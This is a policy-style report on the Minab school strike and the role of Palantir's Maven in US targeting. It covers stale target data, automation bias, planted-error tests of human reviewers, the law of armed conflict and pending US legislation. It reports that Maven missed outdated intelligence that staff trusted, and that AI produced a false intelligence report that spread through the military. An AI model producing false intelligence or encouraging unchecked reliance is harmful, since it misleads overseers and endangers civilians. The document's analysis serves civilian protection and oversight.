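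Bloomberg's September investigation gave the software a larger role, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who said Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day. EconoTimes adds that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. According to Erfan, some had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

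These accounts agree that the database entry was wrong and that people had failed to correct it, but they differ over whether the software made the error harder to catch. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on that point because its sources took part in the review, whereas some of Albergotti's were describing how targeting usually works. But Bloomberg's account doesn't show that AI caused the strike. Albergotti's sources thought the base had probably been on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades, so the base could have been attacked without Maven.

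Maven raised no alert, so a person could approve the strike without disagreeing with the software. If staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, they made an error of omission. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is consistent with Bloomberg's description of Maven as informing a human process.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If Central Command staff expected the software to find such deficiencies but Palantir did not, nobody was checking for them.

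### What the evidence rests on

Much of the story depends on people whom the news organisations do not name.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The building was visibly separate from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| An analyst identified the school years before the strike | An anonymous US official, and the Los Angeles Times report |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Three anonymous CNN sources |
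| Work on the no-strike lists stopped after staff cuts | Bryant, speaking on the record |
| Maven recommended the site and staff trusted it too much | Anonymous people involved in the Pentagon review, cited by Bloomberg |
| Palantir changed Maven after the strike | Palantir's statement to Bloomberg |

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 23 October 2026. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings to it in April, according to Cohen. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls in July for the findings to be released. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible,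 but in July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

Cohen's sources said that Central Command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, even though it was still launching strikes and other commanders could have learned from the interviews. The DIA almost always conducts a detailed review of all the intelligence after a notable strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered one. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at once.

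### Why a confidence score can miss old data

Suppose software compares a new radar image with a database entry for a naval building and reports a 98% match, because the walls and roof have the right shape and position. If the label "naval building" is ten years old, the score does not measure whether the navy still uses it.

A simple formula shows how quickly an entry can become unreliable. Let p be the probability that the entry was right when someone last checked it, h the share of such sites that change use each year, and t the number of years since the check. If changes happen at a steady rate and none are reversed, the probability that the entry is still right is:

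p × (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>

If p is 0.99 and 2% of buildings change use each year, the probability falls to 0.81 after ten years. The table uses invented rates of change to show how long an entry's probability stays above an action threshold of 0.95.

| Site | Share changing use each year | Time until the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | 0.1% | About 41 years |
| Building on the edge of a base | 2% | About two years |
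| Rented house | 10% | Less than five months |

A higher threshold shortens these times. At 0.98, which might suit a building where a mistake could kill many people, the entry in the second row would last only six months. An armed force could estimate the real rates by rechecking a random sample of old entries and counting how many had changed.

The screen should show the age of the data separately, even if the software also uses it to lower the score. A reviewer who sees only "81%" might ask for a sharper image of the roof, but if the screen also shows "use last confirmed in 2013", the reviewer knows to find out who is in the building now.

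The date on an entry must be that of the newest evidence someone examined, because the date of the last edit or review can mislead. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. If each review had reset the date, the entry would have looked recent even though its evidence was old.

The software should block approval of any target with an old entry until someone has checked the entry against new evidence. Displaying the entry's date would not have been enough at Minab, where the software already carried warnings. If a commander can lift the block, the software should require a reason for each target and record who gave it, so that nobody can clear a thousand warnings with one order.

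Such a rule would delay some strikes, mainly on targets that can wait. The block would not apply to a launcher that a drone found five minutes ago, because its data is recent. A building with a ten-year-old entry will usually still be there after a day's delay. The main exception is a building that matters only for a few hours, for example because enemy commanders are meeting there. Staff presumably have new intelligence about the meeting, but they still need to check who else is inside.

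### Whether more review time would have helped

A reviewer who spent an hour on the Minab entry instead of a minute would still have seen the same wrong label. Albergotti notes that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. The organisation also had about seven years to act on the analyst's note. The analyst's tool was not connected to the target database, and extra time at the approval step would not have changed that.

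But the analysts who were updating entries before the war did run short of time, according to CNN's sources. More time could have prevented the strike if they had used it to get new evidence instead of rechecking the database. A recent image might have shown people in the yard, and a few minutes of searching business listings might have revealed the school.

Staff probably had enough time to recheck the targets. By Caine's account, they had planned the opening strikes for months or longer, and the United States and Israel chose when to attack. If a fresh check took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for 42 analysts. The work could take several times longer and still be manageable over months. The shortage of time at Minab was therefore largely self-imposed.

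### What Central Command changed

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before it authorises strikes. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from September, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also get more open-source (publicly available) information about civilian activity near a target.

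The refreshed data and the open-source material address the fault at Minab most directly, because they add evidence from outside the old entry. The value of the AI check depends on the data it uses. Suppose 50 planned targets are wrong, and a check against new evidence would catch 40. If 30 of the 50 errors come from old entries that the AI also relies on, it will miss all 30. At the same success rate, it will catch 16 of the other 20, leaving 34 wrong targets instead of 10. For the 30 errors from old entries, reviewers would see two checks that agree, although both used the same bad data.

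New sources can be wrong too. A school may be missing from an online map, or an enemy may label a barracks as a school to protect it. A person should therefore investigate when sources disagree. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own.

AI can also add false information to the intelligence that another AI system later checks. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Staff had used AI to produce the report, which circulated in the US military during the war, and the military had already begun planning a response. If a report like that stays in a database, software that looks for supporting evidence may treat it as confirmation. Each report needs a record of its original sources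 so that a reviewer can tell whether two reports are independent.

The new flags could also make staff less careful. Even before Maven had the new checking features, some staff reportedly trusted it to warn them about old data. Now staff have more reason to assume that an unflagged entry is sound. The screen should therefore show which checks the software ran and how recent the evidence was, and make clear when the software found nothing new to compare.

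Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school, an analyst can remove the school from that day's target list, but the database entry will stay wrong until someone changes it. The analyst's 2019 note failed for the same reason. To prevent a repeat, each confirmed error needs a named person who must correct the official entry, and other users should see a block on that entry until that person corrects it.

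## Testing whether review catches errors

An inspector can find some failures by reading the software's records. If reviewers approve targets within seconds and never open an image, they aren't checking the targets. But good records don't prove that reviewers catch mistakes, so the inspector also has to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers stop.

### What the records can show

The inspector can start with the time spent on each item. If skilled analysts need at least 40 seconds to compare two satellite images, a reviewer who approved after 12 seconds did not make that comparison. The share of approvals that were too fast is more useful than the average time, which can hide them. For example, nine approvals at 12 seconds and one at 20 minutes average more than two minutes. A long time proves little, since the reviewer may have been doing something else with the case open.

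Records of which evidence reviewers opened before approving a recommendation fill part of that gap. Staff reviewed the school building at Minab several times without correcting its entry in the target database, so the inspector should count how often reviewers open the original image, or any source outside the database, separately from how often they open the entry. But reviewers who know that someone counts opened images can click on them without looking.

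A low rejection rate alone can't show whether reviewers are checking a system's recommendations, because they would also reject few if the system were good. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of Viogén, software that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which the guide says raises doubts about whether they were judging for themselves.

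Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20. At one, ten recommendations are wrong, and reviewers stop eight of those and 12 right ones. At the other, 100 are wrong, and reviewers stop ten of those and ten right ones. Both reject 2%, but one lets two errors through and the other lets through 90. In general:

rejection rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The inspector uses planted errors to measure d, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop, and planted sound recommendations to measure f, the share of right ones they stop. The system's error rate, e, can then be estimated as (rejection rate − f) / (d − f). When errors are rare, a small mistake in measuring f can change this estimate a lot. At the better headquarters f is 1.2%, and an inspector who measured it as 1.6% would estimate the system's error rate at 0.5% instead of 1%.

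Breaking down rejections by confidence score reveals more. In this invented example, three teams each review 300 recommendations with well-calibrated scores.

| Confidence score | Recommendations | Expected errors | Team A rejects | Team B rejects | Team C rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100 | 35 | 2 | 100 | 32 |
| 85% | 100 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 97% | 100 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Team A must be missing most of the errors among the doubtful items. Team B seems to reject everything below a cutoff, which reviewers can do without looking at the evidence. Team C's numbers are consistent with careful review, but also with rejecting a third of the low-scoring items at random. Planting errors with high scores would expose both shortcuts, because reviewers who go by the score will approve them.

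### What airports found

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for more than 20 years. Their X-ray machines add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

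*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items. The odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher for screeners whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher.

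The planted images were easier to detect, though. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted ones. In an earlier study, screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. A planted-error score is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for predicting how many real errors reviewers will miss.

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison of individual screeners, in which 70% of the variation between scores reflects real differences between people. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard, which took 214 images on average. The number of images needed rose during the study because nearly all screeners came to score about 90%, which made them hard to tell apart. They may have become better at the job or learned to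 recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score gets that high.

If a test of airport baggage screeners has no usable data on false alarms, a screener who flags every bag gets a perfect score. Airports can avoid this by inserting complete images of prepared bags, some of them harmless. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) found that scores were reliable in a system that used complete images, but not in one that added items to images of passengers' bags. The paper also recommends using a large library of representative items and paying attention to viewing angle and clutter.

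People tend to miss things they rarely see, and planting fake threats at a checkpoint makes threats less rare. The measured catch rate may therefore be higher than the rate at a checkpoint without fakes. The timing of the test also matters. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. Inspectors should therefore spread planted errors over the whole shift.

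### Planting errors among real targets

A missed fake bomb harms nobody, but a planted target that a reviewer fails to catch could lead to a real strike. The software must therefore block every planted item before anyone can assign a weapon to it, whatever the reviewer answers. Planted items should also never enter the official target database. If a headquarters can't guarantee both, it should run the test on a copy of the queue.

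The errors used in the test should resemble ones the system and its users have made. Examples are a drilling rig labelled as a launcher, a correct label on a vehicle parked beside a clinic, and a building whose entry is ten years out of date. To test for errors of omission, the inspector can remove the warning from the old entry and see whether anyone notices its date.

Reviewers need to know the result soon after they answer, but that feedback may mislead them. Buser and colleagues note that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contained no fake threat. A targeting analyst who rejects a recommendation and learns that it was not a test might abandon a valid objection. This is another reason to let a refusal stand until a second person has checked it.

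Planted errors also use up review time. At the invented headquarters, which completes 240 half-hour checks a day, planting one error in every 20 checks makes 12 a day. The inspector would have 50 results for the team in just over four days. Judging individual reviewers would take much longer, because collecting 100 results for each of the ten would take 83 days.

### How many cases a test needs

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval for their true rate runs from about 67% to 89%. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%. Dividing 50 errors evenly among five types leaves ten of each, and catching eight of ten gives an interval of 49% to 94%. The inspector needs about 290 planted errors per team to have a four-in-five chance of telling a team that catches 80% from one that catches 70%.

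A system that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. So 300 trials without an error support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so supporting a claim of less than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

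To check a stated accuracy, the inspector can use this formula, where p is the stated accuracy and m the margin of error:

number of cases = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Testing a stated accuracy of 95% to within three percentage points takes about 200 cases with known answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. Three hundred frames of the same ten trucks, filmed on one afternoon, are closer to ten cases than to 300. The results also apply only to the kinds of terrain, weather and target the test included.

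### Why results from the field mislead

It is hard to test review on actual strikes, because staff may never establish what was at a site. After the 2019 raid in Barisha, the survivor and the US military still disagreed about whether the men in the vehicle were farm labourers. The cases that staff can settle are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strikes are wrong. Because a wrecked launcher is easy to recognise, staff settle half of the correct strikes but only one in ten of the wrong ones. The 460 settled cases then include ten errors, so the error rate appears to be about 2% when it is really 10%.

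Rejected targets rarely get follow-up, so nobody usually learns whether the reviewer caught an error or rejected a correct recommendation. A headquarters could use a drone or satellite to re-examine a random sample of them. This would use sensors that commanders want elsewhere, but without it they can only guess f.

Results can also arrive too late to be useful. Planting 300 errors at 12 a day takes 25 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. A 25-day test would use up most of that time, and a software update halfway through would mix results from two systems.

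### Exercises, replay and live sampling

| Method | How the inspector knows the answer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | The organisers placed the targets | Can reproduce time pressure, long shifts and jammed links | Staff know that nobody will die |
| Replay of past cases | Someone established the truth later | Several teams can review the same case, with and without the score | Cases with a known answer may be the easier ones, and staff may remember them |
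| Planted errors in the live queue | The inspector made the error | Real workload, and reviewers don't know which items are tests | The errors may look artificial, and a software fault could let one through |
| Live sampling | A second, slower review gives a likely answer | Real cases with real mistakes | The answer is uncertain and may come after the strike |

Replay is the quickest method, so it suits a new model or a software update. Exercises are better for measuring how far the catch rate drops when recommendations arrive faster than usual. Once the system is in use, testers can plant errors to track the catch rate from week to week, and sample live recommendations to check whether those errors still resemble the system's real mistakes.

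EDPS warns that sampling after the fact can find harm only once it has happened, and can miss it entirely in cases nobody samples. It recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. The inspector then has to correct for the uneven sampling rates. Suppose the second review covers 50 of 100 low-scoring items and 90 of 900 high-scoring ones, and finds ten errors in the first group and three in the second. The uncorrected error rate is 13 in 140, or 9%. Scaling each group's errors up to its full size gives about 20 among the low-scoring items and 30 among the high-scoring ones, or 5% of all 1,000 items.

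If two people review the same items without seeing each other's answers, the overlap in the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 16, and eight of these are the same. The second reviewer found eight of the 20 errors the first one found, or 40%. If the second reviewer found 40% of all errors, there are 40 in total. Together the two found 28, so both missed 12. The real number is probably higher, because reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things.

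### What to log

None of these tests works without a record of what the reviewer saw at the time. For each recommendation, the log should contain:

- the confidence score exactly as the screen showed it, with the software version, because a later version may score the same image differently
- the date and source of the newest evidence, plus any warnings and the name of anyone who dismissed them
- when the reviewer opened the case, opened each piece of evidence and decided
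- the reviewer's answer before and after seeing the system's
- the reason for the decision, whether it was an approval or a refusal
- what staff later learned about the target, and how sure they are.

An inspector from outside the reviewers' chain of command should keep the list of planted errors and a copy of the log that headquarters can't edit.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep readable traces of a model's reasoning. A trace can help an investigator find where a false claim entered an assessment, but it may not match how the model reached its answer.

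CSET recommends that units using decision-support systems pass regular certification and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. It also recommends that a designated officer in each unit record both system flaws and users' mistakes. The certification could include a planted-error test.

### Public test requirements in the United States

The Pentagon requires tests of how people and AI work together, but sets no minimum rate for catching errors. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected system behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Testers must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring changes that call for new tests. The manual excludes generative AI, so its procedures don't apply to language models such as Claude.

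Test methods are less advanced than these requirements suggest. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, lists "calibrated trust" and human-machine teaming as areas to test. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), also from the Department of Defense, describes the department's measures of such teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

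According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon can also waive testing requirements that are not in a statute, through a board created by the January 2026 strategy. The board could presumably waive parts of the manual, but it cannot waive an act of Congress.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models.

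| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on AI in each area of work |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system |

As of early December 2026, only the June deadline has passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether it met that deadline. The act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of completing each task, so missing a deadline does not trigger a briefing.

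The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and time periods for validating models. It need not include a measure of how well reviewers catch a model's errors, though the team can add one. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress set no performance thresholds. They also question the definition of a major system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. Maven has far more users than that, but a targeting tool used by 50 specialists would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, however dangerous its mistakes.

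The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer heads the team. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the same official also leads AI adoption across the department, which had reported 378 uses by February. The Responsible AI Division in that official's office had filled three of its ten posts by then, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

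GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

Maven was already helping to select targets in Iran almost two years before the assessment deadline. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing of such systems before the framework is finished. A headquarters can start testing sooner, because a replay test needs only past cases with known answers and a few days of reviewers' time.

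## What law and policy require

A headquarters that plants errors to test its reviewers may find that they catch 80% of them, but no law or policy sets a required catch rate. The law of armed conflict puts duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever software they use. It sets no minimum time for a review and does not expressly require a person to approve each recommendation. American policy calls for human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon wrote its main directive for weapons rather than for software that recommends targets.

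### What the law asks of someone shown a probability

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but many of its rules are also customary law, which binds every state.

Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A 97% confidence score for "truck" does not establish that the object meets either condition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses the limits of such indicators in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use software to inform a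 decision, but says that technical indicators can never replace the human judgement of whether someone may lawfully attack a person or object.

The ICRC gives the example of a system that is 85% confident a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. A tester can check whether the vehicle is an enemy tank. But the recommendation also implies that the strike would be lawful, which the 85% does not measure.

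When in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat that person as one under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A similar presumption protects places normally put to civilian use, such as houses and schools. The Pentagon once disputed that customary law contained such a presumption. Since 2023, its law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

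None of these texts states how much doubt is too much. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Some military lawyers argue that the certainty required can also vary with the stakes. A reviewer therefore can't look up a lawful minimum score. A cutoff would also treat everyone above it alike, while the presumption protects each person individually. Among people with a calibrated score of 90%, about one in ten is wrongly marked, and the score can't show which, so the reviewer needs evidence about the particular person.

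Planners must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The ICRC says that relying on a single decision-support system's output is unlikely to be enough, and wants users to be able to check that output against another source. As Minab showed, the other source has to be independent of the system.

The duty continues after approval. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, those in charge must cancel or suspend the attack. An analyst who spots a playground in a late image therefore needs a quick way to reach someone who can stop the strike.

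### Proportionality and the reasonable commander

Even a strike on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A probability affects both sides of that comparison. If an object is 80% likely to be a launcher, the commander is weighing civilian harm against an 80% chance of destroying one.

An average casualty estimate can hide a small chance of many deaths. Suppose a building is 90% likely to be empty and 10% likely to have 40 people asleep inside. The average is four deaths, but a strike would kill either no one or 40 people. A reviewer who sees only "expected casualties: 4" can't tell this building from one where four people are always at home, and wouldn't know to ask for a check on whether anyone is there tonight.

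Dorsey is concerned about judging such estimates against a fixed limit. Some armed forces have used a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. With a cutoff of five, a strike on the building in the example would not need that approval. The legal test has no such number, because four deaths might be excessive for destroying a parked truck but not for stopping a missile about to hit a city. Dorsey warns that AI could entrench this reliance on numbers by producing estimates faster and on a larger scale, until commanders treat a calculation as the judgement itself.

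Dorsey accepts that the same tools can sometimes protect civilians, but objects that many people find decision-support systems less troubling than autonomous weapons because they assume a person will correct any errors. The experiments on hurried reviewers give reason to doubt that assumption.

Lawyers judge a proportionality decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time, not by how the strike turned out. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". This standard protects a commander who made a careful decision on evidence that later proved false. The standard also applies to information about the software. A commander who knows that a detector's accuracy fell by half in snow would find it hard to defend relying on its usual score in a snowstorm.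 It would also be hard to defend bypassing a warning that an entry was out of date, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

The standard can also count against a commander who ignores a machine. Commanders must assess information from all available sources, and the ICRC says well-designed software may help them do so. A commander who dismissed a reliable warning that civilians were in a building would have trouble defending that decision as reasonable.

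### Whether haste can lower the standard

Governments usually interpret "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with a minute before a missile arrives can do less than a planning staff with a month. The treaty does not specify what happens when an armed force itself causes the shortage of time.

A commander could argue that tempo is a military consideration, because hitting 1,000 targets on the first day may destroy launchers before they fire, and a slower campaign could lead to more deaths on the attacker's side. On this view, a reviewer with seven minutes for each target has taken every feasible precaution by using those minutes well.

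But the duty to take precautions also binds those who plan an attack. In the earlier example, ten reviewers could do 240 half-hour checks in a day. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes for tomorrow leaves them about seven minutes for each. The commander could instead order 240 strikes, bring in more reviewers, or postpone the strikes on fixed buildings. When the commander sets the schedule, a half-hour check is still feasible for any target that can wait.

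The second argument is stronger, because otherwise a force could reduce its legal duties just by issuing more orders. A fast campaign can still be lawful under this argument, but the commander must be able to say what the speed gained for each kind of target. The software's ability to produce 1,000 targets does not explain what was gained.

The ICRC calls for enough time and space for human deliberation but does not propose a minimum number of minutes. It points out that "tactical patience", or slowing down to understand a situation, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, citing sources that include a 2016 US Army guide. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection will gradually weaken if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment.

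### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon has treated "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because a ship's missile defences and a planned air strike need different levels of human judgment.

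The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, cueing them to an operator and ranking those the operator has selected, so a recommendation program built into a missile battery can fall under the directive. A planning platform such as Maven can send the same kind of recommendation to an officer who then assigns an aircraft, but the platform is not itself a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore argue that the directive does not cover decision support.

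Maven's users are still bound by the law of armed conflict, their rules of engagement and ordinary targeting procedures. But no requirement specific to systems like Maven makes anyone show, before use, that the person at the screen can exercise real judgement. The advocacy group ARI (2026) told the congressional defence committees that even for weapons, federal law does not clearly forbid AI from selecting and killing a human target without real human control. A directive is also easier to change than a law.

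In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an "AI-first" strategy, which also calls for new models within 30 days of release. Under the strategy, the department is to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as its users intend. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The rewrite could bring recommendation software under the directive or loosen the requirements for weapons, and the order does not settle which.

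President Trump has said that people will keep making lethal decisions. "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he told Time magazine in April, according to Good Morning America (2026). This promise rules out AI making lethal decisions alone, but it sets no standard for the people who approve its recommendations.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered in January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

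Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that weapons that operate without human involvement might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop such weapons. He said it wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

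The two sides took similar public positions on human involvement but disagreed over who should guarantee it. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should set limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. The argument for a contract term is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but cannot change a contract alone.

The court ruling in August ended the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but one company's terms can't set the standard for the whole military because the Pentagon has other suppliers, including OpenAI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration from June in which the Pentagon's AI chief said that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran.

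The outcome makes little difference to a hurried reviewer. Anthropic's limit concerned weapons with no person involved, so it did not prevent Claude from helping to prepare a target list that someone then approved in seconds.

### The hearing of 16 September 2026

A congressional hearing on 16 September was partly about the quality of human approval of AI recommendations. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools and raised the question of whether existing legal mechanisms were sufficient. The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but cannot write legislation.

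Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure human control. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or a company that supplies the software, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' concerns than of how reviewers work.

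### Bills before Congress

The two versions of the annual defence act for 2027 are the bills most likely to change the rules. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law.

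Section 1524 of the House bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes wording from the committee stage that lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation. At these steps, software narrows the choices before a commander sees them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the measure a "big change" and pointed out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who act as a check on each other. The Pentagon would still write most of the details.

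The Senate bill is more specific. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the system, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the setting where it operates. Staff would train to question and override its outputs. Liang adds that the systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

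A working stop button would satisfy part of that definition even if the reviewer had no time to decide whether to press it. The requirement that reviewers understand the setting is harder to meet. An inspector could test their understanding by asking them, after a decision, who was near the target and how old the evidence was.

The Senate text also bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Liang, it does not ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand addresses.

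Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, expressly treats target recommendation for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use. Before the armed forces used such a system in operations, an under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that it met certain conditions, including realistic tests, a record of known failures, clear override procedures and logs that investigators can use. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice of a new category of use, with the names of the accountable decision-makers and operators. In extraordinary circumstances, notice could come up to 48 hours after first use.

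Just Security reports that the bill also requires systems to send uncertain or unusual outputs for additional human review. How well this works depends on how accurate the confidence scores are. Suppose a system must refer every recommendation scored below 90%, and 500 of its 1,000 recommendations are scored 95% but are right only 81% of the time. The system would refer none of those 500. If testers rescaled the scores to match the results, it would refer all of them, and at half an hour per check, the headquarters would need 250 more hours for review. Even after rescaling, the system may not refer a drilling rig that it identified as a launcher with 97% confidence.

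Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban only if the weapon's error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. This test would not apply to Maven, because a person still decides, but Maven's image recognition would have failed it, with a reported accuracy of 60% against 84% for analysts. The Senate's defence bill adopts Slotkin's ban and drops the waiver.

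Just Security finds that none of the bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. They also give little detail on what training against automation bias should contain, and do not address the pace of a campaign. Most of their reporting rules concern technical failures, and few require records of civilian harm or of staff relying too much on a system. The incident repository in the Senate bill would at least include near misses. If headquarters reported errors that reviewers caught, investigators could see what kinds of mistake had nearly led to a strike.

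### International texts and British plans

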